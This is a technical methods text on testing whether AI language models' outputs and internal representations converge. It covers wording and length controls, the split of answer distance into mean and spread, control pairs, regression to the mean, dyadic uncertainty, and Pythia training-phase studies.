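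Subtracting the overall mean from every vector, a common remedy for the shared direction, can reverse a result if the vectors are then rescaled. Liu and Shu re-analysed an experiment in which writers who had received an idea from an AI wrote more similar stories. After subtracting the mean and rescaling the vectors to length 1, they found the opposite effect under all three encoders. The stories written with AI ideas lay closer to the mean, so little remained of their vectors after the subtraction, and rescaling magnified those remainders. The distance D from the previous section avoids this problem because subtracting the same vector from everything, without rescaling, doesn't change D.

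Liu and Shu used the same distance to compare left-wing and right-wing commenters on Reddit, matching comments of similar length. In one forum, the distance between the two groups fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. Controlling for length removed one apparent trend in their data but left clear evidence of a real convergence between the groups.

Once length and format are equal, one can reduce the remaining differences in style by using a model outside the comparison to paraphrase both answers, with the same instructions each time. It must rewrite both, since rewriting only one would add a difference in style. The paraphrasing model tends to reuse certain phrases, which will make all the answers somewhat more alike, so the answers in the same-prompt baseline need the same treatment. A person should also check a sample, since a paraphrase can drop an unusual idea or replace it with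 a common one.

A fourth control sorts pairs of unaltered answers into bands by word overlap and compares the similarity scores within each band. The band boundaries must stay the same across all dates.

The researcher can then check the result by labelling ideas without embeddings, as Schaeffer and colleagues did when they gave a language model only the text of the answers. If two answers have the same label, they agree, whatever their cosine similarity. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, used a similar method on a large scale. They asked 29 models for solutions to climate change and had a language model extract keywords from the answers. They then grouped a sample of 12,000 keywords with a clustering algorithm, corrected the groups by hand and assigned the remaining keywords automatically. This produced 48 topics, and a manual check found that 89% of the assignments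 were right. The method is not fully independent of embeddings, because it uses them to group the keywords, but keywords have no layout and hardly any length to affect the grouping.

The last step is to use a second encoder, which is most informative if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Two encoders that both respond to wording rather than meaning will agree with each other and still be wrong. In Liu and Shu's data, mpnet was the encoder least affected by length, but it passed only 8.2% of the triplets in the test by Blair and colleagues.

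### An invented case

Suppose a researcher compares two model families at two dates, using the same prompts, and finds that their average cosine similarity has risen from 0.70 to 0.76. She divides the pairs of answers into two bands, depending on whether their word overlap is low or high:

| | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, low-overlap pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mean similarity, high-overlap pairs | 0.82 | 0.82 |
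| Share of pairs with high overlap | 25% | 62.5% |
| Average over all pairs | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The first average is 0.75 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.70, and the second is 0.375 × 0.66 + 0.625 × 0.82 = 0.76. The average score within each band stayed the same, so the increase comes entirely from the larger share of pairs in the high-overlap band. That share grew by 37.5 percentage points, and the bands' averages differ by 0.16, which gives 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.06.

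If 25% of the later pairs had high overlap, as before, their average would still be 0.70, so the rise to 0.76 comes from the larger share of high-overlap pairs. If that share had instead stayed at 25% while scores rose to 0.72 in the low band and 0.88 in the high band, the average would also have risen from 0.70 to 0.76, but wording could not explain it, at least as far as the bands capture differences in wording. Overlap can also increase within a band, so several narrow bands are better than two if there are enough pairs to fill them.

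### When the adjustment removes real agreement

The table does not prove that the models' ideas stayed the same, because converging ideas could produce the same numbers. Suppose one family used to compare time to a thief and the other to a river, and both now prefer the river. Their answers will share words such as "river", "flows" and "current", so many pairs will move into the high-overlap band because the models now agree. Holding word overlap fixed would then remove the convergence the researcher was looking for. Statisticians call this overadjustment, which means controlling for a consequence of the thing one wants to measure.

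In the study by Blair and colleagues, the same four encoders were 58 to 65% accurate at predicting which of two real statements a participant would prefer. Three of them did far worse on the artificial triplets. Blair and colleagues attribute most of the difference to wording, because people who share a stance often share words. In ordinary text, shared words are therefore some evidence of agreement, though weak, and a correction that discards them loses that evidence.

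A researcher can separate the two explanations by labeling whether each pair expresses the same idea. Suppose 30% of the pairs in the invented case did so at the earlier date. If the share is still 30% at the later date, the models have adopted similar wording without agreeing more often. If it has risen to 60%, they agree more often, which explains some of the extra shared words. The researcher can also check whether word overlap has risen among only the pairs that express the same idea. If it has, the models' wording has converged too.

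Stock openings, linking phrases and common function words reveal little about the idea being expressed, so adjusting for overlap in them is safer than adjusting for overlap in content words like "river". Adjusting for length is safer still, because two models can agree or disagree at any length. A report should still give the unadjusted score alongside the adjusted one, because shared wording matters to someone who worries that chatbots are making everyone's prose sound the same.

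## How to test whether two models have moved closer

Baselines and controls for wording make a similarity score easier to trust. A test for convergence then asks whether the distance between two models fell by more than chance, or a change affecting all models, would explain. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the axis, such as training steps or release dates, and say what should have moved closer: individual answers, average answers or internal representations.
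2. Fix the inputs, the sampling settings and the encoder.
3. Measure the distance at the first point.
4. Repeat the measurement at every later point.
5. Estimate the change in distance, and work out which model moved.
6. Compare the change with the change in control pairs.
7. Report the uncertainty, treating models rather than pairs as the independent units.

It is best to settle the first two steps before seeing any distances. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the axis or encoder that shows the largest fall.

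### Keeping the measurement the same

The prompts should be worded identically at every date. In the paraphrasing test by Jiang and colleagues, rewording alone made a difference of 0.04, which could easily be mistaken for a trend. The set of prompts also has to stay the same. If a newer model refuses the prompts on which models used to differ most, the average distance falls even though none of the remaining answers has changed. Using only prompts that every model answered at every date prevents this.

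The same encoder can produce different vectors when the same text is embedded again. Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed embeddings for old answers with the encoder the original study had used, and warn that recomputing can shift cosine statistics by up to about 0.016. It is therefore safer to save the texts from every date and embed them all together at the end.

A second measure is a useful check, though it may confirm the direction of a result better than its size. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared how similar a model's repeated answers are with how similar different people's answers are, using 448,500 texts in 13 languages. The study first measured similarity with embeddings, then repeated the comparison by counting shared four-character sequences. The two measures agreed on whether the model's answers or the people's were more uniform in 97.7% of the 299 combinations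 of model and language, but the rank correlation for the size of the gap was only 0.71.

A study can miss early convergence if it starts measuring too late. Fehlauer and colleagues followed one family of language models from step 0, but another family, MultiBERT, has no saved checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so they could not observe any early convergence in it. Measuring at more than two points also helps, because if the distance between models rises and then falls by the same amount, measurements at the start and end alone will show no change.

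For internal representations, the shuffling calibration has to be repeated at every point, since the chance level can change along with the score.

### Which model moved

Output embeddings share one coordinate system, so we can follow each model separately. Let a and b be the average answer vectors of models A and B at the first date. By the later date, A has moved by u and B by v. The change in the squared distance between them is

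‖(a + u) − (b + v)‖² − ‖a − b‖² = ‖u − v‖² + 2(a − b) · (u − v)

This is easier to read with the starting distance written as r. Let p be how far A moved toward B along the straight line between their starting positions, and q how far B moved toward A along the same line. Either is negative if the model moved away. Then

change in squared distance = ‖u − v‖² − 2r(p + q)

Suppose A moves from (0, 0) to (2, 3) while B moves from (6, 0) to (6, 3). Here r is 6, p is 2 and q is 0. The difference between the two movements is (2, 0), whose squared length is 4. The squared distance therefore changes by 4 − 24 = −20, from 36 to 16, and the distance falls from 6 to 4. The whole decrease comes from A moving toward B. Both models also moved up by 3, which had no effect on the distance.

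If u and v are equal, the movement is parallel and the formula gives zero, as with the pair of points that both moved by 3. It also gives zero if neither model moved. Reporting how far the midpoint between the models moved, which is the length of (u + v)/2, distinguishes these cases. In the example above, the midpoint moved by about 3.2, which is more than the decrease in the distance between the models.

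In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random movement is nearly perpendicular to any given line, so p and q are close to zero. The term ‖u − v‖² is never negative, so two models that drift independently tend to separate. If both models move by 0.1 in random directions, their squared distance grows by about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A clear fall in distance is therefore unlikely to come from random drift alone.

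We can't subtract vectors that belong to different coordinate systems, so this formula doesn't work for internal representations. A cruder method does. It compares each model's earlier version with both versions of the other model. For the example above, the distances are:

| | B, earlier | B, later |
|---|---|---|
| A, earlier | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| A, later | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The later A is closer to the earlier B than the earlier A was (5.0 versus 6.0), so A approached B. The later B is further from the earlier A than the earlier B was, so B did not approach A. Researchers can also fill in such a table using CKA or the Kullback–Leibler divergence if they still have the earlier versions.

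### Approaching the same target

It is tempting to infer convergence from progress. If two models are both getting better at predicting text, surely they are becoming more alike? Not necessarily. Here, the target is at (0, 0), and both models get closer to it:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Position of A | (10, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Position of B | (10, −1) | (5, −5) |
| Distance from each model to the target | 10.05 | 7.07 |
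| Distance between the models | 2 | 10 |

The models began with almost the same error and ended with quite different ones. The small language models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied also grew less alike, though each kept improving.

An identity that Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use to prove results about independently trained models makes the relationship exact. Let E_A and E_B be the squared distances of the two models from the target, and E_M the squared distance of their midpoint. Then

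(distance between A and B)² = 2(E_A + E_B − 2E_M)

At the start, the midpoint is (10, 0), and the identity gives 2(101 + 101 − 200) = 4, the square of 2. At the end, the midpoint is (5, 0), and the identity gives 2(50 + 50 − 50) = 100, the square of 10. Averaging the two models at the start barely reduces their squared error, from 101 to 100, because both are wrong in the same way. Averaging them at the end halves it, from 50 to 25, because their errors partly cancel out.

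The same identity applies to models that predict numbers, with mean squared error in place of squared distance from the target. The more that averaging two models' predictions reduces the error, the more the models disagree. If averaging doesn't help at all, they agree, even if both are badly wrong.

Two models that both reach the target exactly must still agree, because E_A and E_B are then zero, and so is the distance between the models. If they are only near the target, they agree approximately, because they can be no further apart than the sum of their distances from it. In the example, that limit falls from 20.1 to 14.1, which allows the actual distance to rise from 2 to 10.

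On a multiple-choice test, two models that each answer 99% of questions correctly can disagree on at most 2% of them. If each answers 90% correctly, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%. Eaton and colleagues point out that very few settings allow near-perfect prediction. A request for a metaphor about time, for example, has no single correct answer. Better scores are therefore weak evidence of convergence unless they are close to perfect, so researchers have to measure the distance between the models directly.

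### Average answers and spread

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the distance between two answers depends on more than how far apart the models are. Let X be the vector of a random answer by model A, with average a, and let Y be that of a random answer by model B to the same prompt, with average b. We can write the difference between them as

X − Y = (a − b) + (X − a) − (Y − b)

The last two terms average to zero, and they are independent because the models answer separately. When we square the difference and take the average, all the cross terms therefore vanish:

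average ‖X − Y‖² = ‖a − b‖² + V_A + V_B

V_A is the average squared distance of A's answers from their mean (A's spread), and V_B is the same for B. So the distance between the two models' answers can fall because their average answers moved closer, or because either model became more repetitive.

Suppose two companies both make their chatbots less varied:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between average answers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
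| Spread of A | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Spread of B | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Expected squared distance between answers | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the vectors have length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the average similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.85. On a chart this would look like convergence, although neither model's average answer has moved toward the other's. The rise still matters, because a user who consults both chatbots will see more similar answers than before. But it comes from the models' answers becoming less varied, so the remedy is different from the one for convergence, and more varied sampling might be enough to reverse it.

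A study needs at least two answers from each model to each prompt at each date to separate changes in the models' average answers from changes in the spread of each model's answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* collected one, and acknowledges that this gives only a point estimate of a model's range of answers. A trend in such data may come from the averages, the spreads or both.

Even with repeated answers, the squared distance between the two models' average answers is slightly too high. If we average m answers from each model, the excess is (V_A + V_B)/m on average, because each average still contains some random noise. With five answers from each model, the example above would give about 0.16 at the earlier date and 0.14 at the later one, so the squared distance would falsely appear to fall by 0.02. The quantity D, introduced earlier for comparing chatbots, avoids this error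 because it uses only pairs of separate answers.

But D compares only averages. If model A always answers at 0 on a line, while B answers at −1 half the time and at 1 the other half, D is 0, although the models never give the same answer. Replacing squared distances with ordinary ones fixes this:

energy distance = 2 × average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖

X′ and Y′ are second, independent answers by the same models. In the example, the energy distance is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) notes that the squared version can be zero when only the means are equal. The ordinary version is zero only if the two distributions match, so it is useful alongside D when a model may switch between distinct kinds of answer.

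With many models, one can split the variety of all their answers in much the same way, into the variety within each model and the differences between the models' averages. Schaeffer and colleagues did this when they asked for metaphors with prompts that encouraged originality. Variety increased within models and in the pooled answers. The effect on the differences between the models' averages was weaker, and it was absent by one of the three measures. The prompts therefore widened the range of each model's answers more clearly than they moved the models apart.

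### Control pairs

Suppose the squared distance between two models' average answers falls by 0.07 in a year. If other pairs became closer by 0.05 over the same period, most of the fall may have nothing to do with these two in particular. Subtracting the change in the control pairs leaves the excess:

(−0.07) − (−0.05) = −0.02

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The 0.07 figure shows how much closer the two models are than before, provided the measurement hasn't changed. If we suspect that one of them trained on the other's answers, the relevant figure is 0.02, because a general trend would have affected both anyway.

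The subtraction assumes that, without the suspected cause, the pair would have changed as much as the controls did. Measurements from before the cause could have acted can support or weaken this assumption. If the pair's distance was already following a different trend from the controls' distances, the controls are poor. The controls must also be free of the suspected cause. If every developer trained on answers from the same chatbot, for example, subtracting the controls would remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

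Another useful control is a frozen pair, two old models whose weights the researcher has kept. Rerunning them at each date with the same settings should give the same distance between them, within sampling noise. If it doesn't, the measurement has changed. This works best with downloaded models, because a developer can update a hosted model without changing its name.

Control pairs should start about as far apart as the pair of interest, since distance can't fall below zero. Two models that start 0.03 apart can't move 0.07 closer. Differences in starting distance can also make the comparison ambiguous. Suppose the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.28 for the pair of interest and from 0.20 to 0.15 for the controls. The drop was larger for the pair of interest in absolute terms (0.07 versus 0.05) but smaller in percentage terms (20% versus 25%), so which group appears to have converged more depends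 on the measure used.

Raw cosine similarity between two models has a ceiling below 1. It can't exceed the mean of the two models' similarities to themselves, because the squared distance between two averages can't be negative. For the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-1B, the ceiling is 0.814. Their similarity could rise above that only if at least one of them became more repetitive.

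### Regression to the mean

Suppose 100 pairs of models are all 0.30 apart, but each measurement is off by about 0.05 in either direction. A researcher studying convergence might pick the pairs that look furthest apart, since they have the most room to move closer. These have an average measured distance of, say, 0.37. When she measures them again with fresh answers, the errors are new, and the average comes out near 0.30. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the pairs seem to have converged by 0.07 although nothing has changed.

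Economists have argued about the same problem for decades, because they want to know whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) traces the problem to a 1933 review by the statistician Harold Hotelling of a book by Horace Secrist. Secrist had grouped businesses by their size in the first year of the data and found that the groups' averages moved closer together over time. Hotelling pointed out that if one grouped the same businesses by their size in the last year, the averages would move apart. The "real test," he wrote, was whether the variance among individual businesses fell.

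Friedman found the same fallacy in work by distinguished economists. In a chart of 16 industrialized countries, those with lower productivity in 1950 had grown faster up to 1979. When Friedman plotted growth against productivity in 1979 instead, the relationship largely disappeared, except for Japan and the United States. He still thought the countries had converged, because the variation among them had fallen.

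Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, showed that a regression of growth on starting income can give a coefficient of either sign even when the distribution of incomes doesn't change. But Sala-i-Martin (1996), in *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis*, kept both tests and gave them separate names. Beta-convergence means that poorer economies grow faster, and sigma-convergence means that the dispersion of incomes among economies falls. Sala-i-Martin found both among the US states, the prefectures of Japan and the regions of several European countries. Among 110 countries, however, the dispersion rose, and poorer countries grew faster only after the analysis adjusted for the different income levels that countries were heading toward.

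Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, show how the two can come apart. If every economy closes a fraction β of its gap in each period but also receives random shocks, the variance of (log) incomes follows

new variance = (1 − β)² × old variance + variance of the shocks

With β = 0.2, an old variance of 1 and shocks with a variance of 0.5, the new variance is 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14. Dispersion rises even though every economy is, on average, catching up. Something similar seems to have happened across 3,058 US counties between 1970 and 1998. There was strong evidence of catching up, but the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.273 to 0.289.

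Hotelling's test, which looks for a fall in a group's variance, is the right one for judging whether AI models have moved closer together. The average squared distance over all pairs in a group is exactly twice the group's variance (calculated with n − 1 in the denominator), so if one falls, the other does too. Evidence that unusual models tend to become more typical is not enough, since other models may become unusual in the meantime.

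Hotelling's test assumes equal measurement error in the years compared. In a footnote, Friedman credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with pointing out this weakness. Better data could therefore account for part of the apparent convergence of national economies between 1860 and 1940. For chatbots, the spread of a model's answers plays the same role as measurement error. If that spread shrinks, the variance among individual answers falls even when the models' averages don't change.

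Regression to the mean also affects comparisons between pairs. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019) studied this in speech in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*. (They use "difference-in-difference" for the change in distance, without control pairs.) They simulated 10,000 experiments in which 50 pairs of speakers varied at random and never influenced each other. In 70.8% of the experiments, speakers who started further from their partners appeared to converge significantly more. Those who started very close tended to appear to diverge, because random variation could bring them only slightly closer but could move them much further apart.

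The alternative they recommend predicts a speaker's later value from both speakers' earlier ones:

later A = c₀ + c₁ × earlier A + c₂ × earlier B + noise

Here c₁ measures how consistent A is, and c₂ measures the pull toward B. In the same simulations, this method produced the false link with starting distance only 2.5% of the time. It needs many pairs and works on one feature at a time, such as answer length or the share of answers that use a certain metaphor. Sanker and Cohen Priva accept that the change in distance can still detect convergence on average across many speakers. Problems arise when researchers use that change to rank individuals or groups that began at different distances.

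Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing pairs without looking at their starting distances. If they need distant pairs, they can use one set of answers to select them and a fresh set to measure how far apart the models start.

### Pairs that share a model

Twenty models form 190 pairs, but these are not 190 independent data points, because a change in one model's style changes all 19 pairs that include it. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) describes the same problem in political science, where a new leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country.

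The effect on the uncertainty can be large. Suppose the change in distance for models i and j is the sum of a contribution from each model and a contribution specific to the pair, all independent and with variance 1. For N models, the variance of the average change is

4/N + 2/(N(N − 1))

With 20 models, this variance is 0.205, which gives a standard error of about 0.45. If we wrongly treat the 190 pairs as independent, each with a variance of 3, the variance of the mean is 3/190 and the standard error is about 0.13. The correct standard error is 3.6 times as large, so a result that seemed highly significant may be well within the range expected by chance.

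Aronow and colleagues ran simulations with this kind of error and found that the usual methods grossly understated the uncertainty. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) explains that a common precaution, treating repeated measurements of the same pair as a cluster, still ignores the dominant source of variance, which comes from different pairs that share a member. Aronow and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for these shared members, but they consider it reliable only with about 50 to 100 units, more than many model comparisons include.

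Another option is to resample whole models:

1. Draw models at random from the study, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. Keep every pair among the drawn models, except pairs of a model with itself.
3. Recompute the average change in distance.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the study follows developers over several releases, each resampling draw should take a developer's whole lineage, because successive releases of one family are related. Resampling is still only approximate when there are few lineages.

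The uncertainty that the resulting interval covers depends on what the researcher draws. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* drew one model from each family in each release period, 1,000 times. Its intervals show how much the trend depends on which model represents a family, and the study describes them that way. But every family present in a period stays in every draw, so the intervals can't show how much the result might differ with another set of developers.

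With only two models, you can resample only the prompts and the answers. Each resample should keep all the answers to a prompt together, from both models and both dates, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. The interval then describes how these two models would compare on other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't generalize to other models. Two training runs also can't establish how a training recipe usually behaves. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds for each model size, which gives ten pairs but only five independent runs.

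### Showing that nothing changed

A study can find no significant change in distance because it used too few prompts or models, so that result doesn't show that the distance stayed the same. To support a claim of no movement, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest change they would still consider negligible, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside it. This is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin.

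With a margin of 0.02 in either direction, the results might be:

| Estimated change | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.005 | −0.013 to 0.003 | No meaningful change |
| −0.005 | 0.020 | −0.038 to 0.028 | Undecided |
| −0.010 | 0.003 | −0.015 to −0.005 | A real but negligible fall |
| −0.050 | 0.010 | −0.066 to −0.034 | Convergence |

The top two rows have the same estimate, and an ordinary test would find no significant change in either. Only the more precise study supports the conclusion that the models stayed about as far apart as before.

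Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the result, and they need a reason for their choice. One way to justify a margin is to compare it with a difference that people already understand. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the squared distance between the average answers of two GPT-4o versions released three months apart was about 0.10, so a margin of 0.02 is about a fifth of that distance. The margin should also be larger than the changes that come from measurement alone, which researchers can find by measuring a frozen pair of models more than once.

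Equivalence tests matter most for claims of parallel movement, because two models that move in parallel stay the same distance apart. Supporting such a claim requires evidence that each model moved and an interval for the change in distance that falls entirely within the equivalence margin.

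## What happens between models during training

Researchers can compare two models from the start of training if they save both before either has learned anything. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for language models by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia family. There are now ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each and has 154 public checkpoints, including step 0. The seed changes both the starting parameters and the way the software shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences. Two runs learn from the same documents, but any difference between them could come from either the starting parameters or the arrangement of the data.

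### Four phases in the outputs

Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at all five sizes. Their checkpoints were steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000, 2,000 and so on, doubling up to 128,000. At each checkpoint, they gave every run the same text, 4,662 tokens long, and compared the runs' predictions for each next token. Their measure is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between seeds:

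expected divergence = average of KL(p_A ‖ p_B) over pairs of runs A and B and over contexts

A context is the text before a given token, and p_A and p_B are the two runs' predictions for what comes next. The average went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Tokens read by the end | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion | Falls quickly |
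| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to 128,000 | 270 billion | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models |

In the uniform phase, all tokens are still about equally likely, and little changes because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is tiny. The random starting weights do make some tokens slightly more likely than others, in a different pattern for each seed. If this noise shifts the log-probability of each token by about 0.5, the expected divergence between two runs is about 0.5², or 0.25, which is low but can still fall.

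The difference between the models' predictions falls as the models learn how common each token is. At this stage, a model predicts "the" more often than "zebra", but its predictions barely depend on the preceding words. The models all approach the same token frequencies because they learn from the same documents and the frequencies are simple enough for every model to approximate well.

The sharp divergence begins when the models start to use context. Given "The doctor told the", one run might rely mostly on the last word and another on "doctor". Both predict better than before, but in different ways, so the models get closer to the target while moving further apart from each other.

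The reconvergence starts around when the models get better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this ability by how much more easily a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it sees the previous 400 tokens instead of only 50. Earlier research links this improvement to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also stabilize training.

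The only evidence for that is timing, and Pythia's learning rate changes direction at about the same point, rising for the first 1,430 steps and then declining. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this warm-up may have distorted the early phases. The warm-up can't be the only influence, because the three smallest sizes share the same learning rates but differ in how much their runs converge. Training the same models with a longer warm-up would show whether the phase boundaries shift too.

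The phases were broadly the same when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also separated and slowly reconverged, but the checkpoints needed to see any earlier phases are missing.

### Small models and rare words

The smallest models barely reconverge. The distance between runs mostly levels off after step 2,000 and ends about where it began. Training still changes why the runs differ, from random noise at step 0 to having learned different things by the end.

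Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. A plausible reason is that a small model can't represent all the patterns in its training text, and the seed influences which ones it leaves out. Van der Wal and colleagues found another sign of limited capacity. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on their tests dropped at every size except 410 million parameters, and it dropped most in the smallest models. They cite earlier work that attributes the drop to having too few internal dimensions for the output vocabulary.

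The average over all tokens also hides large differences between words. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted the contexts by the token that actually came next. The runs stayed fairly close after step 256 when that token was frequent, but when it was rare they separated sharply and ended up further apart than at the start of training. The runs' predictions also ended up closer for function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", than for content words, such as nouns and adjectives.

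Grammar probably explains part of this. After "it depends", the next word is very often "on", but after "she bought a", thousands of nouns are possible. Frequency matters too. The training data contains "of" in an enormous number of contexts but a rare surname in only a few, so predictions about the surname depend more on the starting weights and the order of the data. Function words tend to be frequent, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore put frequency and part of speech into one regression, and the results supported both patterns. Frequency had almost no effect until about step 256, as one would expect if the models weren't yet using context.

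The divergence ranged from 0.013, where the next token was "ptions", a word ending that is easy to predict from the word's beginning, to 2.87, where it was "LEY", a fragment in capitals. Two runs could therefore converge on ordinary text, which is mostly common words, while diverging on a test made up of unusual names.

### How large are these distances?

A divergence of 0.1 means little without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, provide a yardstick. They had each model assign a log-probability to the same 10,000 texts, which gives a vector of 10,000 numbers per model. After centring these vectors, they could estimate the divergence between two models from the squared distance between them:

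KL(A, B) ≈ ‖q_A − q_B‖² / (2N)

Here q_A and q_B are the centred vectors and N is the number of texts. The method uses the probabilities of whole texts, so the models don't need to split text into the same tokens. Dividing by the average text length gives a result in bits per byte, and one byte is roughly one letter of English.

| Comparison | Median divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
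| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Finished 410-million-parameter Pythia runs with different seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Two models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Two models chosen at random | 2.2 |

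Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of unpredictable information per byte. The distance between seeds is about a sixth of that. Changing the seed seems to matter less than fine-tuning a model or even compressing it. However, the rows of the table come from different sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little. Two finished models trained from different seeds are still about 11 times as far apart as two late checkpoints of one run.

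The figure for seeds leaves out two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, which had loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) during training. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified them as the only outliers in accuracy among all the runs. Kishino and colleagues found that both were much further from the other seeds than those seeds were from each other, and excluded them.

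Fehlauer and colleagues, however, included seed 3, which is in four of their ten pairs at that size. Their average therefore probably overstates how far apart normal 410-million-parameter runs are at the end of training, and may understate how much these runs reconverge. Plotting each pair separately would reveal this kind of problem, because the pairs that share the faulty run would stand out.

Kishino and colleagues also show why distances between weights are a poor substitute for distances between outputs. Late in training, the squared distance a run's weights have travelled grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, while the divergence between its outputs grows only with about the 0.2 power of that number. Over an interval ten times as long, the squared weight distance is about ten times as large, but the output divergence is only about 1.6 times as large.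 Many different sets of weights produce nearly the same predictions, so a model's weights can keep changing after its behaviour has largely settled.

### Internal representations align early

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, followed internal representations instead. To compare two networks, they looked for the map M that brings one network's activations Y as close as possible to the other's, X:

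minimize ‖X − YM‖²

They then reported the correlation between X and the mapped activations, using three kinds of map. A linear map can rotate and stretch the activations in any way, a Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect them, and a permutation can only reorder the neurons. In the earlier example, where two networks' activations differ by a quarter turn, a Procrustes map would align the two perfectly, but a permutation would not.

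The main experiments used pairs of image-recognition networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. Procrustes alignment was nearly as high as linear alignment, so most of the difference a linear map could remove between seeds was rotation.

Kapoor and colleagues also measured untrained networks. Training raised average Procrustes alignment by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. The earliest layers already matched well before training, and their alignment changed little or, in some cases, fell slightly. In the deeper layers, most of the final alignment came from training.

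Kapoor and colleagues compared the networks before training and after each of the first ten epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The networks trained for 80 epochs in total on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the increase in similarity between networks happened within the first epoch, long before accuracy levelled off. The researchers saw the same pattern in vision transformers and in networks that learned from images without labels.

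Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the alignment comes from shared inputs, architecture and early training dynamics rather than from the final solution to the task. To test whether networks align early because they are all following one path toward that solution, the researchers compared each early checkpoint with a fully trained network. Again, most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch.

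The timing is good evidence that networks don't have to master a task before their representations align, but weaker evidence that the task plays no part. In one epoch, a network sees every labelled image in the training set and may learn much of what it needs for the task. The networks trained without labels show that labels aren't necessary, but they had a training objective too. Training pairs of networks on the same images with shuffled labels would test the task's role more directly. Architecture alone can't explain the alignment, because the untrained networks had the same architecture and aligned much less in their deeper layers.

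Alignment also peaked early in language models. Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia models with 160 million parameters at all 154 checkpoints. Procrustes alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 3,800 to 4,800. It then levelled off or fell slightly, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text through 300 billion tokens of training.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found a similar timescale with a different design. They compared checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with a finished Mamba model, which processes text without the attention mechanism that transformers use. CKA and mKNN reached their final levels by step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training. Because the Mamba model was fixed, any change in these scores came from changes in Pythia. Pythia's representations kept changing after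 the scores had levelled off. For example, the share of variation along their main direction did not settle until about a quarter of the way through training.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their measures might miss gradual changes later in training. Another study of the same Pythia runs suggests this is a serious concern.

### Different measures, different curves

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared two runs with different seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes, using 29 checkpoints and 627 sentences. For every neuron in one run, they found the neuron in the other run whose responses correlated most strongly with its own, then checked the correlation on new sentences. They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the two runs' tables of sentence similarities and, like Procrustes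 alignment, is unaffected by rotations.

At every size except the smallest, neuron matching peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and partly recovered. RSA peaked and declined in the small models, but rose throughout training in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Two runs can therefore become more similar by one measure while becoming less similar by another.

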